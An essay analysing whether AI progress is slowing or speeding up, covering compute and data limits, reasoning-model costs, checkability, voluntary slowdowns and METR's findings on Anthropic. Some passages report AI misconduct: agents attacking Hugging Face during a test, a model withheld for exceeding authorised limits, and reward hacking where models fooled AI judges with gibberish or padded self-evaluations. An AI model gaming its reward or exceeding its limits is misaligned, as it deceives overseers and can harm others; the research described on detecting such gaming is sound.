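An obvious weakness of the comparison is that AI companies have customers, whereas moon landings made no money, as Carlini acknowledges. In Storyboard18's *Anthropic Chief Dario Amodei warns of AI bubble*, a report of a December 2025 talk, Amodei says that Anthropic's revenue went from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and a projected $8 billion to $10 billion in 2025, but that it would be unwise to assume this growth will continue. Companies have to decide years in advance how much computing capacity to order. If they order too little, they can't serve their customers,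 and if they order too much, they may go bankrupt.

Because of this lead time, a loss of confidence among investors would take a year or two to affect the models. The data centres of 2028 depend largely on decisions that companies have already made or are making now. Anthropic has been selling shares to the public since November 2026, which gives it another source of money but also exposes it to swings in the stock market. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, its shares had already fallen below their offer price once within the month.

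Even a company with unlimited money needs enough electricity. Suppose its computing power grows fivefold each year, while its chips do 40% more calculation per watt each year. Its power use then grows about 3.6 times a year (5 divided by 1.4). A company starting with a 100-megawatt data centre would need nearly 1,300 megawatts after two years and over 16,000 after four, roughly the output of sixteen large nuclear reactors. The 40% is an assumption, but a much higher figure would only postpone the problem. If efficiency doubled every year, the company would still need about 3,900 megawatts after four years. A single funding round can end a shortage of money, but power stations and transmission lines take years to build.

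Memory chips matter more now that models reason at length. A processor has to keep the model's parameters and a working record of the text so far in fast memory close by. This record grows with the length of the reasoning, and each conversation or agent needs its own. A company could therefore have plenty of processors but too little memory to run as many long tasks as its customers want.

More compute is also of limited use without more data. Kaplan and colleagues found diminishing returns when either model size or data stayed fixed while the other grew. Under the Chinchilla law, data should grow with the square root of compute, so if compute grows fivefold a year, data must grow about 2.2 times a year, or 56 times over five years, and people don't write that much new text. Kaplan's law, which is less accurate, implied only about ninefold growth in data over the same five years, so the data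 limit would have arrived later.

Developers have partly overcome this by using text that the models write themselves. Carlini gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had its v3 model attempt hard problems. It then trained the model on the successful attempts, which produced the reasoning model r1. This method supplies almost endless training material, but mainly in subjects with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming.

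### The "wall" of late 2024

The slowdown seemed to arrive in November 2024. The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* said that there had been no major leap in language models since GPT-4, and that OpenAI and Google were reportedly struggling with delays and disappointing results. Anthropic had planned to release Claude Opus 3.5 that year but now said only that it would come at some point.

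Critics felt vindicated, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who called it "just a fantasy" that more scaling would turn language models into general human-level AI. He was quoted in *Is artificial intelligence's meteoric rise beginning to slow?*, an AFP report published by Hürriyet Daily News. In the same report, Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, said that the "bigger is better" approach was bound to reach a limit, and Scott Stevenson, who runs a legal AI firm, blamed reliance on language data. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted "There is no wall" without elaborating.

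Evidence from the next few months supported both sides. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which was pretrained with far more compute than GPT-4, and Carlini found it only slightly better on essentially every benchmark. But reasoning models were improving very quickly. OpenAI had released o1-preview two months before the debate peaked, and o1, o3 and DeepSeek's r1 followed with much higher scores in mathematics. By March 2025, Carlini wrote that people who had recently declared a plateau were already naming a new limit that they said models would never pass.

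Two years later, OpenAI's loss figures suggest that the critics were right about pretraining. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the company's chart shows little difference between the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. On this reading, nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining. But ChatGPT still became much more capable over those years, so the critics were wrong about its capabilities, which most people cared about more than pretraining.

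The chart then drops steeply from GPT-5.3 onwards. OpenAI attributes the fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, though it says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. This is some of the best evidence for the input view, because it comes from a company that expects AI to speed up research a great deal. Pretraining had apparently stalled because OpenAI lacked better methods and larger computers, and it resumed when OpenAI had them.

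But the chart may exaggerate both the stall and the recovery. The same post on thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI has admitted the test data are limited. OpenAI may also have changed the way it splits text into pieces after GPT-4. If the new pieces are longer, each is harder to predict, and the chart would hide some real progress after GPT-4. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on the same data with the same way of splitting text and got a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that the low recent figures are not peculiar to OpenAI's models, but it is not evidence about the earlier flat stretch.

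Marcus has since suggested more broadly, in Prospect's *Chatbots may not get better. Look at how search engines got worse* (2025), that AI may be following an S-curve, in which rapid improvement levels out. He thinks further progress will need "neurosymbolic" methods, which combine neural networks with explicit rules about how the world works, and that there may be a long pause while researchers master them.

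S-curves are common in technology but very hard to recognise from the lower half. Suppose three quantities all start at 1 and at first double every year, but one levels off at 100, one levels off at 1,000 and one never levels off. After three years they are at about 7.5, 7.9 and 8, and these differences are too small for any measure of AI progress to detect. After seven years they are at about 56, 114 and 128. A forecaster who sees steady doubling can therefore conclude that the ceiling isn't close, but learns very little about where it is.

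A new method can also start another S-curve before the last one has flattened. This seems to have happened in 2024, when reinforcement learning took over from pretraining. In January 2026, Amodei described the result as "a smooth, unyielding increase" behind all the talk of walls and breakthroughs. Lockwood quotes him in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei* and compares this to how people kept reinterpreting Moore's law, the old rule about the number of transistors on a chip, so that it survived. The comparison is fair, because if "scaling" can mean more pretraining one year and more reasoning the next, the failure of any one method can never be evidence against it.

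The episode shows that a stall in one input is poor evidence of a stall in AI, but not that a new method will always turn up in time. Reinforcement learning on language models couldn't work well until the models were good enough to learn from it, and researchers may or may not have a comparable method ready for the next stall. Carlini thought each new trick might be harder to find than the last.

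### Whether reasoning is a more expensive way to improve

Ord argues that the methods that kept progress going in 2024 will reach their limits sooner than pretraining did. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, he says that the growth of pretraining had stalled and that developers were instead scaling reinforcement learning and the compute used for each answer. He thinks both methods bring less improvement than pretraining did for the same resources.

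In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord uses OpenAI's benchmark results for its reasoning models to compare the gains from reinforcement learning and inference compute. He finds that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference compute typically takes about 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning. If that ratio holds throughout, using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning improves results only as much as letting the model think 10 times longer.

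Reinforcement learning still looked cheap at first, because companies started from almost nothing. Suppose that pretraining a model costs 100 units and reinforcement learning costs 1. Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold raises the total from 101 to 110, or by 9%. The next tenfold increase raises it to 200, which is 82% more, and the one after that to 1,100, which is five and a half times as much. The first steps add little to the total and can happen within months, but later ones cost as much as any other kind of scaling.

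In *The Scaling Sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* (February 2026), Ord estimated that reinforcement learning could grow about tenfold before it used as much compute as pretraining, and that companies could afford another tenfold increase after that. He expected "a bit of slowdown this year", though not necessarily much. By his ratio, this hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning would give about the same gain as a tenfold increase in inference.

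That would leave longer reasoning as the main way forward. A company can spread the cost of training over all its users, but it pays for longer reasoning with every question. Ord adds in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that charts of time horizons leave out what the work costs. If a model needs a hundred times as much compute to complete a task ten times as long, its time horizon may be rising while it becomes less and less worth using.

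Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* accepts that when a model can already solve a task by thinking longer, doing so is often more efficient than further reinforcement learning. But it makes three objections. The cost of reaching a given level of ability falls rapidly, so an answer that is expensive this year may soon be cheap. There is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and developers have probably become much more efficient at it since o1 and o3. Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to do things it couldn't have done however long it thought, and an exchange rate between training and inference compute doesn't capture that.

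Redwood Research, an AI safety group, disputes Ord's argument about costs. It compares what an AI system spends on a task with what a person would charge for it, and finds that this ratio hasn't risen with newer frontier models or, among the tasks the models complete, with longer tasks. It then caps the AI's spending at 1/32 of the human cost. If the person charges $100 an hour, the cap is about $3 for a one-hour task and $50 for a sixteen-hour one. With this cap, the time horizon still doubles about every three months.

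This seems a strong reply to the claim that rising horizons come merely from spending more on inference. Costs normally grow in proportion to the size of the job, and Ord's worry applies only if they grow faster. His point about reinforcement learning is harder to dismiss, although it rests on OpenAI's published charts and matters less since the revival of pretraining in 2026. METR also found that growth in compute does not explain Anthropic's recent acceleration, which is a difficulty for any account based on inputs alone.

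Running the best models is still expensive. In early December, thezvi quoted figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis on usage limits for $200-a-month subscriptions. A Claude subscriber could use up to $11,726 worth of Claude Opus 5.5 at the prices developers pay, but only $2,460 worth of Claude Fable 5.2. These figures reflect list prices rather than the cost of running the models, and many subscribers never get near the limits. However, a company with compute to spare would have less reason to limit one model so much more tightly than another.

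### Slowing by choice

In 2026 companies also began to hold back inputs they had. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks, after its agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. In September it paused training its most capable models again. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so users of OpenAI's best model waited roughly a month longer than planned for a new one.

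In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) made the general case for a slowdown. He said that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI, and that the attack on Hugging Face showed what a more capable swarm of agents might do. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He did not want training to stop, and he expected progress to "still seem fast".

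*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, turned this into an outline for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, but still called a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". By then, according to the Straits Times, Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest, paused the general release of new frontier models, and adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei recommended waiting 60 to 90 days. He said that no safety incident had caused the pretraining delay, and that the company had used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security issues.

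A delay lowers the pace of progress only if it recurs with every generation of models. If Anthropic starts one model six weeks late, that model and its successors may all arrive six weeks late, but the doubling time stays the same. If a generation takes six months, a delay of 14 days each time would add about 8% to the cycle, and 60 to 90 days would add a third to a half. The true effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait and would lose only the extra help that the new one gives. So Anthropic's current rule can hardly slow progress much, but the one Amodei recommends might.

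Critics have doubted that companies will slow down at their own expense. In June, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he didn't think the call was genuine and that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". Thezvi notes that Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". The delays since then count against the harshest reading, but a company that sets its own delays can also end them. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, the congressman Greg Casar says slowing down is not enough and that he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too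 powerful for humans to control.

The larger obstacle is that a company or country that slows down alone may lose its place. Anthropic says that a meaningful slowdown would need several leading laboratories in several countries to agree, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* describes as an extremely complex process of arms control. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all supported Amodei's September proposal. President Trump rejected it, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI development and preserve American dominance.

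OpenAI has suggested a way to measure compliance if companies do agree. Its November post proposes common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, that developers would promise not to cross until they can understand and monitor their models better. The company expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers object that a low loss doesn't prove a model is accurate, and that Microsoft's AI chief says different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote the post, has not proposed a first limit or a date for one.

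## The view that progress is fast only where answers can be checked

Pretraining gives a model some grasp of every subject people write about, but reinforcement learning helps mainly with whatever developers can reward. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called training against automatic checks the major new stage of 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). If progress now depends on this training, chatbots should improve fastest at work that a computer can mark. Computers can mark mathematics and much of programming, but mostly can't mark judgement, taste, good writing or knowledge of what a particular person wants.

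### What a reward needs

Karpathy set out the argument in *Verifiability* (2025). Older software automated tasks that people could spell out as rules, such as bookkeeping, while AI automates tasks whose results a program can check, because a model can practise them. To practise, it must be able to start again, make many attempts and get an automatic score for each. Skill at anything else has to come from imitating people or from generalisation, where developers can only keep their "fingers crossed".

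In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei turns the same idea into a "verifier's law", under which the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easy the task is to check. Checking is easiest when everyone agrees on what a good answer is, each check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, and the score follows quality closely and ranks answers instead of only passing or failing them. A sudoku is slow to solve but easy to check. Anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it was good for people.

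Wei believes that within a few years AI will solve any solvable problem that has all five properties. He points out that most benchmarks have been easy to check and that AI has so far solved them. This is weaker evidence than it seems. As Wei also says, a benchmark that was hard to check would struggle to become popular, so there are few failures on such benchmarks to compare with the successes.

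### Two training steps

Suppose the problem is to find how many whole numbers divide 360 exactly. The answer is 24. Karpathy described a training step of this kind to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025. The model makes, say, 100 attempts, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. Three are right and get a reward of 1, and the other 97 get 0. A common training method called GRPO then compares each attempt with its group:

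advantage = reward for this attempt − average reward of the group

The average is 0.03, so each right attempt has an advantage of 0.97 and each wrong one has −0.03. (GRPO usually rescales these numbers.) The training program adjusts the model so that every piece of text in the three right attempts becomes more likely, and every piece in the others slightly less likely. Checking the answers takes almost no computation, and nobody has to read the attempts.

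The method is crude because training rewards everything in a correct attempt, including any wrong turns. Karpathy calls this "sucking supervision through a straw", since a long piece of work yields only a single number as feedback. The method still works, presumably because wrong turns appear more often in failed attempts than in successful ones, so over many problems training favours the useful steps.

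Now suppose a user wants a message telling her sister that she won't be home for Christmas. The model writes 100 drafts, but there is no answer to compare them with. The user could rate them herself, but at a minute each this would take an hour and forty minutes, for one step of a process that needs thousands. She cares most about how her sister takes the news, and she will learn that for only one draft. Developers could score the drafts by how closely they resemble the message she eventually sent, but that is one good message among many, and this method would penalise any drafts that were better.

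The usual substitute is a second model that acts as a judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) breaks the judge's score into parts:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Suppose the user would give a short, plain draft 7 out of 10 and a long, gushing one 6, but the judge tends to add two points for length and so scores them 7 and 8. The average score is 7.5, which gives the plain draft an advantage of −0.5 and the gushing one +0.5. Training then makes the worse draft more likely. Random noise mostly cancels out over many drafts, but bias doesn't because it pushes scores the same way every time. Another user might prefer the gushing draft, so even a judge with no bias towards length would need information about which user the message was for.

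### Uneven progress

By April 2026 Karpathy had added a second condition. In a talk published as *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (2026), he said that models do best where tasks are "verifiable" and where "labs care". For example, he attributes GPT-4's large improvement over GPT-3.5 at chess to the large amount of chess data that OpenAI had put into its training. He also said that top models could reorganise 100,000 lines of code but might advise someone to walk to a car wash 50 metres away to wash their car.

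His most useful evidence comes from within programming. He said that in December 2025 coding agents became so reliable that he couldn't remember when he had last corrected one. Two months earlier he had told Patel that they were "not net useful" for one of his projects. But he still found their code bloated, repetitive and brittle, and when he asked models to make a small program as simple as possible, they couldn't do it. A computer can easily test whether code runs, but not whether it is elegant. This is one programmer's impression, but working code and elegant code belong to the same subject and share much of the same training data, so comparing them is more informative than comparing mathematics with poetry.

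The condition that "labs care" also makes the view harder to refute. If models suddenly learned to write well, its supporters could say that companies had begun to care about writing, and if they didn't, that nobody had a good reward for it. Outsiders can't easily check either explanation, because companies rarely publish their failed training attempts.

Writing does seem to have lagged. In late November 2026, thezvi reported a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, by the mathematician Levent Alpoge and Claude. The proof is in Lean, so a computer can check every step. The same post called AIs "remarkably bad" at writing. It quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who finds it very hard to get good prose out of any model, and the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who thinks Google's Gemini Neon is "great at writing". No program can settle whether Neon writes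 well, which also makes it hard for a company to train a model to write better.

Piper also found that models write better when she asks them to predict the next scene of an existing detective novel than when she asks them to write. If this is generally true, models have already learned more about good prose in pretraining than their usual writing shows, and the problem is in the later training, which developers can change.

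### Lagging behind and never catching up

Karpathy doesn't think these gaps are permanent. He said that almost everything can be made checkable to some extent, that a "council" of AI judges might give reasonable results for writing, and that nothing fundamental prevents models from improving at taste. Patel sees a different obstacle. He argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that every job involves judgement and context that people pick up as they work, and that these differ from person to person and day to day, so companies can't automate a job by training a fixed set of skills into a model. He still expects human-like general AI within a decade or two, because he thinks researchers will find a way for models to learn on the job.

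Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and Meta's former chief AI scientist, goes much further. He said in a lecture at Brown University that systems which manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart" (*In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, Brown University, 2026). He makes an exception for mathematics and coding. According to Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, he thinks language models work well there because reasoning in those fields consists of manipulating symbols. In other fields, he says, an intelligent system must predict the consequences of its actions, and language models are "completely incapable" of this. In his view, they seem to get smarter because they become familiar with more of the questions people ask.

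On this view, a better reward for writing or advice would not be enough, because the model would still not understand the world. LeCun's alternative is a "world model", based on a design called JEPA. Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence* (2026) explains that such a system builds an internal representation of its surroundings instead of learning mainly to predict the next word. It could then predict the results of possible actions. LeCun has a commercial interest in this approach. Nam's *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026) reports that his company, AMI Labs, is developing these models.

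The Riemann proof did not change LeCun's mind. When Elon Musk took it as a sign that superintelligence had arrived, LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself everywhere, although most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in 20 hours. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes users who answered that the 17-year-old has already had 17 years of training, and that driverless cars already carry customers.

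Driving is fairly easy to check, since cameras and sensors can record a crash or a missed turn, and a simulator can repeat the situation thousands of times. If checkability were all that mattered, driving should have been solved early, so its slow progress gives LeCun some support. But a car must also handle very rare situations without killing anyone, which few chatbot tasks require. LeCun's firmest claim is that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. Even if that is true, it may not limit today's frontier models, which also learn from images and from the results of their own actions in software.

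How much a lag matters depends on the growth rates. Time horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, but if both double every four months, computer operation is only about two years behind. If software horizons instead double every four months and those for some open-ended kind of work every eight, then over two years the first grow 64-fold and the second 8-fold. The gap becomes eight times as wide even though both are improving fast. LeCun's view requires the slower field to level off well below human ability, which a lag observed over a year or two can't show.

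### Replacing the answer key

Developers have been looking for substitutes for automatic checks since before ChatGPT. The oldest is a reward model, a second model that learns to predict human ratings and can then score millions of answers that nobody has read. But it learns what its raters tended to prefer, which may not be what a particular user wants. It may also give high scores to answers that no rater would have liked, and training will tend to make the chatbot produce more of them.

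Written marking criteria, or rubrics, are more specific. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives each question its own list of weighted criteria, and a judge decides which ones an answer meets. In a simple version,

reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all the criteria

For the message to the sister, the rubric might require the draft to say clearly that the user isn't coming (weight 5), give the user's actual reason (3) and stay under 80 words (2). A draft that meets only the first and last criteria scores 0.7. A mathematics problem with a known answer is the special case with a single criterion that a program can check. Rubrics therefore make part of an open-ended task checkable. But dozens of drafts might score 1.0, and the rubric can't identify which one sounds like the user. Adding "sounds like the user" as a fourth criterion would leave the judge with the original problem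 of deciding what sounds like her.

Rubrics seem to help. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work in which combining exact checks for closed problems with rubrics for open questions worked better than using either alone. It also describes mathematics rubrics that penalise bad reasoning even when it happens to reach the right answer. So judges can improve training even where an answer key exists.

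Karpathy thought that rewarding a model with an AI judge's scores might work for 10 or 20 training steps but not for 100 or 1,000. He told Patel about a model that suddenly began to get perfect marks from such a judge for its mathematics. Its solutions started sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", a string the judge had not been trained on and happened to score at 100%. Developers can train the judge to reject that string, but the new judge will make other mistakes.

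Later work found subtler versions of the same failure. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a case in which models added long evaluations of their own answers to fool the judge. The developers responded with extra criteria against such tricks. The paper also notes that models game exact checks, so an answer key doesn't remove the problem.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found that models learned to satisfy the judge used in training without writing better answers. The researchers trained the models on medical and scientific questions, using rubrics to score the answers. Throughout training, they also tested the models on separate benchmarks, where both the training judge and a stronger judge marked the answers. They then hid a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that a trick that raised the score at one step might not raise it at the next. Hiding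 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best. It raised the stronger judge's scores by up to 3% on a hard medical benchmark and 7% on a research benchmark, and narrowed the gap between the two judges' scores.

These gains are modest, and the models have only 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models. The stronger judge is also an AI model, so any bias it shares with the weaker one would go unnoticed. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead simulates the gaming before training, so that developers can repair the rubric first. These papers suggest that Karpathy's 10 or 20 steps need not be a fixed limit, but none of them removes the basic problem that the model is trained to score well with an imperfect judge.

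The remaining reply is that developers may not need a reward for every kind of task. Models trained on checkable problems learn to split a task into parts and work through them. If they also learn to notice their own mistakes, these skills should help with legal arguments and travel plans as well as proofs. Writing and advice would then improve along with mathematics, though probably by less. Experiments on whether skills transfer this way are better evidence in this dispute than any single proof.

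Some kinds of work will be harder to make checkable than others. Code quality may be hard to reward mainly because nobody has built a good enough check, and a company with money and programmers could probably build one. Money helps less with diets, because testing one takes years however good the judge is. The standard for a good personal message varies from user to user, so a developer would need either a lot of information about each person or a model that learns quickly from a few corrections.

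### What the view predicts

If the checkability view is right, models should improve much faster at mathematics than at personalisation and open-ended work. The same pattern should appear within a subject. In programming, for example, the correctness of models' code should improve faster than its readability. On the input view, gains should be broader, at least while pretraining is improving, because better prediction of text should help with prose and advice too. The revival of pretraining in 2026 is therefore a useful test. If models became much better at writing without a new way to reward good writing, checkability would matter less than Karpathy thinks.

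The view also gives a reason why research judgement is harder to automate than the rest of AI research. A change to a training method can be scored with a number, such as the loss, so AI agents can practise finding changes that improve it. It is much harder to score whether a research direction is worth the next six months of work.

The prediction is hard to test because tasks that are hard to reward are also hard to measure. Nearly all popular benchmarks have answers that are easy to check, so an index built from them could keep rising even if models' writing stopped improving, and it could also miss real progress in writing. People can compare answers from old and new models without knowing which is which, but nobody can say whether a new model winning 60% of those comparisons is a bigger or smaller advance than gaining 20 points on a mathematics test. A rough common measure would be how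 long models take to go from a competent beginner's standard to an expert's in each field, as judged by experts in that field.

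## Whether the pace of improvement has already risen

Progress on tests with clear answers sped up in 2024, at about the time reasoning models arrived. Anthropic's internal data suggest that its models began to improve faster again in late 2025. Public test scores support the 2024 speed-up fairly well but barely show the later one, so much of the current dispute depends on figures that only Anthropic and METR have seen.

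### The speed-up of 2024

The best ECI score rose about 90% faster from April 2024 onwards than in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Epoch puts the newer rate at about 15 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 8. METR's time horizons show a smaller change, a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

The frontier has since risen at a fairly steady rate. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 that November, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The rise from GPT-5 to Astra is about 16 points a year, compared with the 14 that Epoch AI fits to the whole period since September 2024. The difference is too small to show a further acceleration. Epoch gives Gemini 3 Pro a range of 151.5 to 158.4, so the pace between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could have been anywhere from about 5 to 30 points a year.

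In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI also tested whether an upward-bending curve describes the record better than a straight line. A more flexible curve nearly always fits the data used to draw it more closely, so Epoch compared how well each predicted data it had held back. Three of four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, and an index Epoch built from mathematics tests. Reasoning models seemed to drive the acceleration.

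These results support one another less than they seem to. The three measures cover many of the same models, and all are weighted towards tasks with checkable answers, where reasoning training helps most. If reasoning models improved more on these tasks than on other work, all three measures would overstate the general speed-up.

METR's doubling times get shorter the later the fit begins, which looks like an even more dramatic speed-up. The last column of the table shows why this is weaker evidence than it appears.

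| Fit begins in | METR's doubling time | Growth in one year | Doubling time if the pace changed only once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 207 days | 3.4-fold | 166 days |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 106 days |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 90 days |

That column comes from an invented history in which horizons double every 210 days until the end of 2023 and every 90 days in 2024 and 2025, with new models spaced evenly. A straight line fitted from 2019 averages many slow years with two fast ones, while one fitted from 2023 includes only one slow year. The fitted doubling time therefore falls from row to row, as METR's does, even though the pace changes only once. METR's three figures are good evidence that horizons grew faster after 2023 than before, but we can't tell from them whether growth was still speeding up in 2025.

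Results for single models don't settle the question either. Claude Opus 4.5 set a record in late 2025 with a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that its 80% horizon was just 27 minutes, about the same as older models', so the model showed a large gain on one measure and almost none on the other. METR's corrections matter less. It first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 14 and a half hours and later cut that to just under 12. If horizons double every 89 days, that correction amounts to less than four weeks of progress.

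*METR Time Horizons* argued that the faster pace would be temporary, and that time horizons would return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute. The ECI shows no slowdown up to September 2026. Time horizons can't be used to test the prediction, because the best models' horizons exceed 16 hours, and METR considers its measurements above that length unreliable.

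### A model ahead of its trend

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first public sign that the pace of improvement might have changed again. Anthropic had fitted a straight line to the AECI scores of its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6, which rose 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, which is about five months of progress at the old rate. Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model that came out soon afterwards, scored only one point above the line.

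In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd considered more mundane explanations for the jump. A single point well above a trend could be a fluke. Anthropic had been behind on the ECI and might just have caught up. It might also have used an unusually large amount of compute for Mythos. The model cost customers about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggested to Todd that it was about five times larger. Such an increase in size brings future progress forward, but a company can't repeat it every few months.

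These doubts were reasonable in the spring, and Opus 4.7 was fairly consistent with them. Testing them required scores for the models after Mythos, many of which Anthropic had not released.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR staff examined Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November. According to the blogger Zvi, who quotes the report at length, the information they could see included test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and internal surveys of how much AI helped each team. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff.

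Its central finding is that since October 2025 the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the earlier rate was close to the 13.6 points a year of Anthropic's own line, the new rate is about 26 points a year, with an interval of 20 to 38. If the index still rises with the logarithm of the time horizon, a doubling time of seven months would fall to less than four, which would be acceleration in the strict sense.

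METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models at "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the interval around 1.9 because it also allows for the possibility that the scores misrepresent how good the models are. The interval covers only the uncertainty in fitting lines to the scores.

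METR attributes most of the present acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research, partly because it is confident that training compute did not start to grow faster. The interviews and surveys are also consistent with AI doubling the pace, though METR gives little weight to the staff's claim to be 12 times as productive. In May, METR had criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

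The acceleration dates from October 2025, when AI agents were much less useful for research than they are now. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and thinks AI's share has grown since. Staff told METR that AI still speeds up research mainly by assisting people rather than by working on its own.

Outsiders can check very little of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its conclusions, disclose that there were redactions and describe which findings depended on the removed evidence. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report's opening, includes METR's admission that the public must rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal. METR adds that much of the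 removed evidence allowed several plausible readings, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit it together. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic defended the redactions, saying that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that revealing them could help other companies go faster.

METR's researchers did not start out expecting this result. They write in their report that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and depends on compute. According to Zvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. These expectations make wishful reading of the evidence less likely, but they don't replace the missing data.

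### How the estimate grew in six weeks

Anthropic's own figures rose during the autumn. Zvi reports that the system card Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 estimated about 1.7 times, and METR estimated 1.9 times in November. All three figures lie within METR's interval, and each new estimate could draw on more recent models than the last, so the rise does not mean that progress sped up that much in six weeks.

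Much of the evidence that progress has sped up comes from unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of them, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October. Zvi says that with public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once with Mythos and otherwise continued at the old rate. That is hard to argue once the unreleased models are included, because they show the steeper growth continuing for several more months.

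However, adding internal models can make progress look faster than it is, because companies often release a model months after training it. Suppose that progress is steady and that every public model comes out three months after its training ends. A model trained in October 2025 then appears on the chart in January 2026. If an internal model trained in October 2026 appears at its training date, a year of progress seems to have taken nine months, and the apparent rate is a third higher than the true one. A fair comparison uses the same kind of date, either training or release, for both periods. This error would account for some of a 1.9-fold speed-up, but nowhere near all of it.

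The apparent change in pace also depends on the date chosen to separate slower from faster growth. Anthropic's earlier straight line ran through Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model, four months after METR says growth sped up, so the change was evidently not obvious at the time. Scores vary around any trend by chance, and choosing the date after seeing them tends to exaggerate the change.

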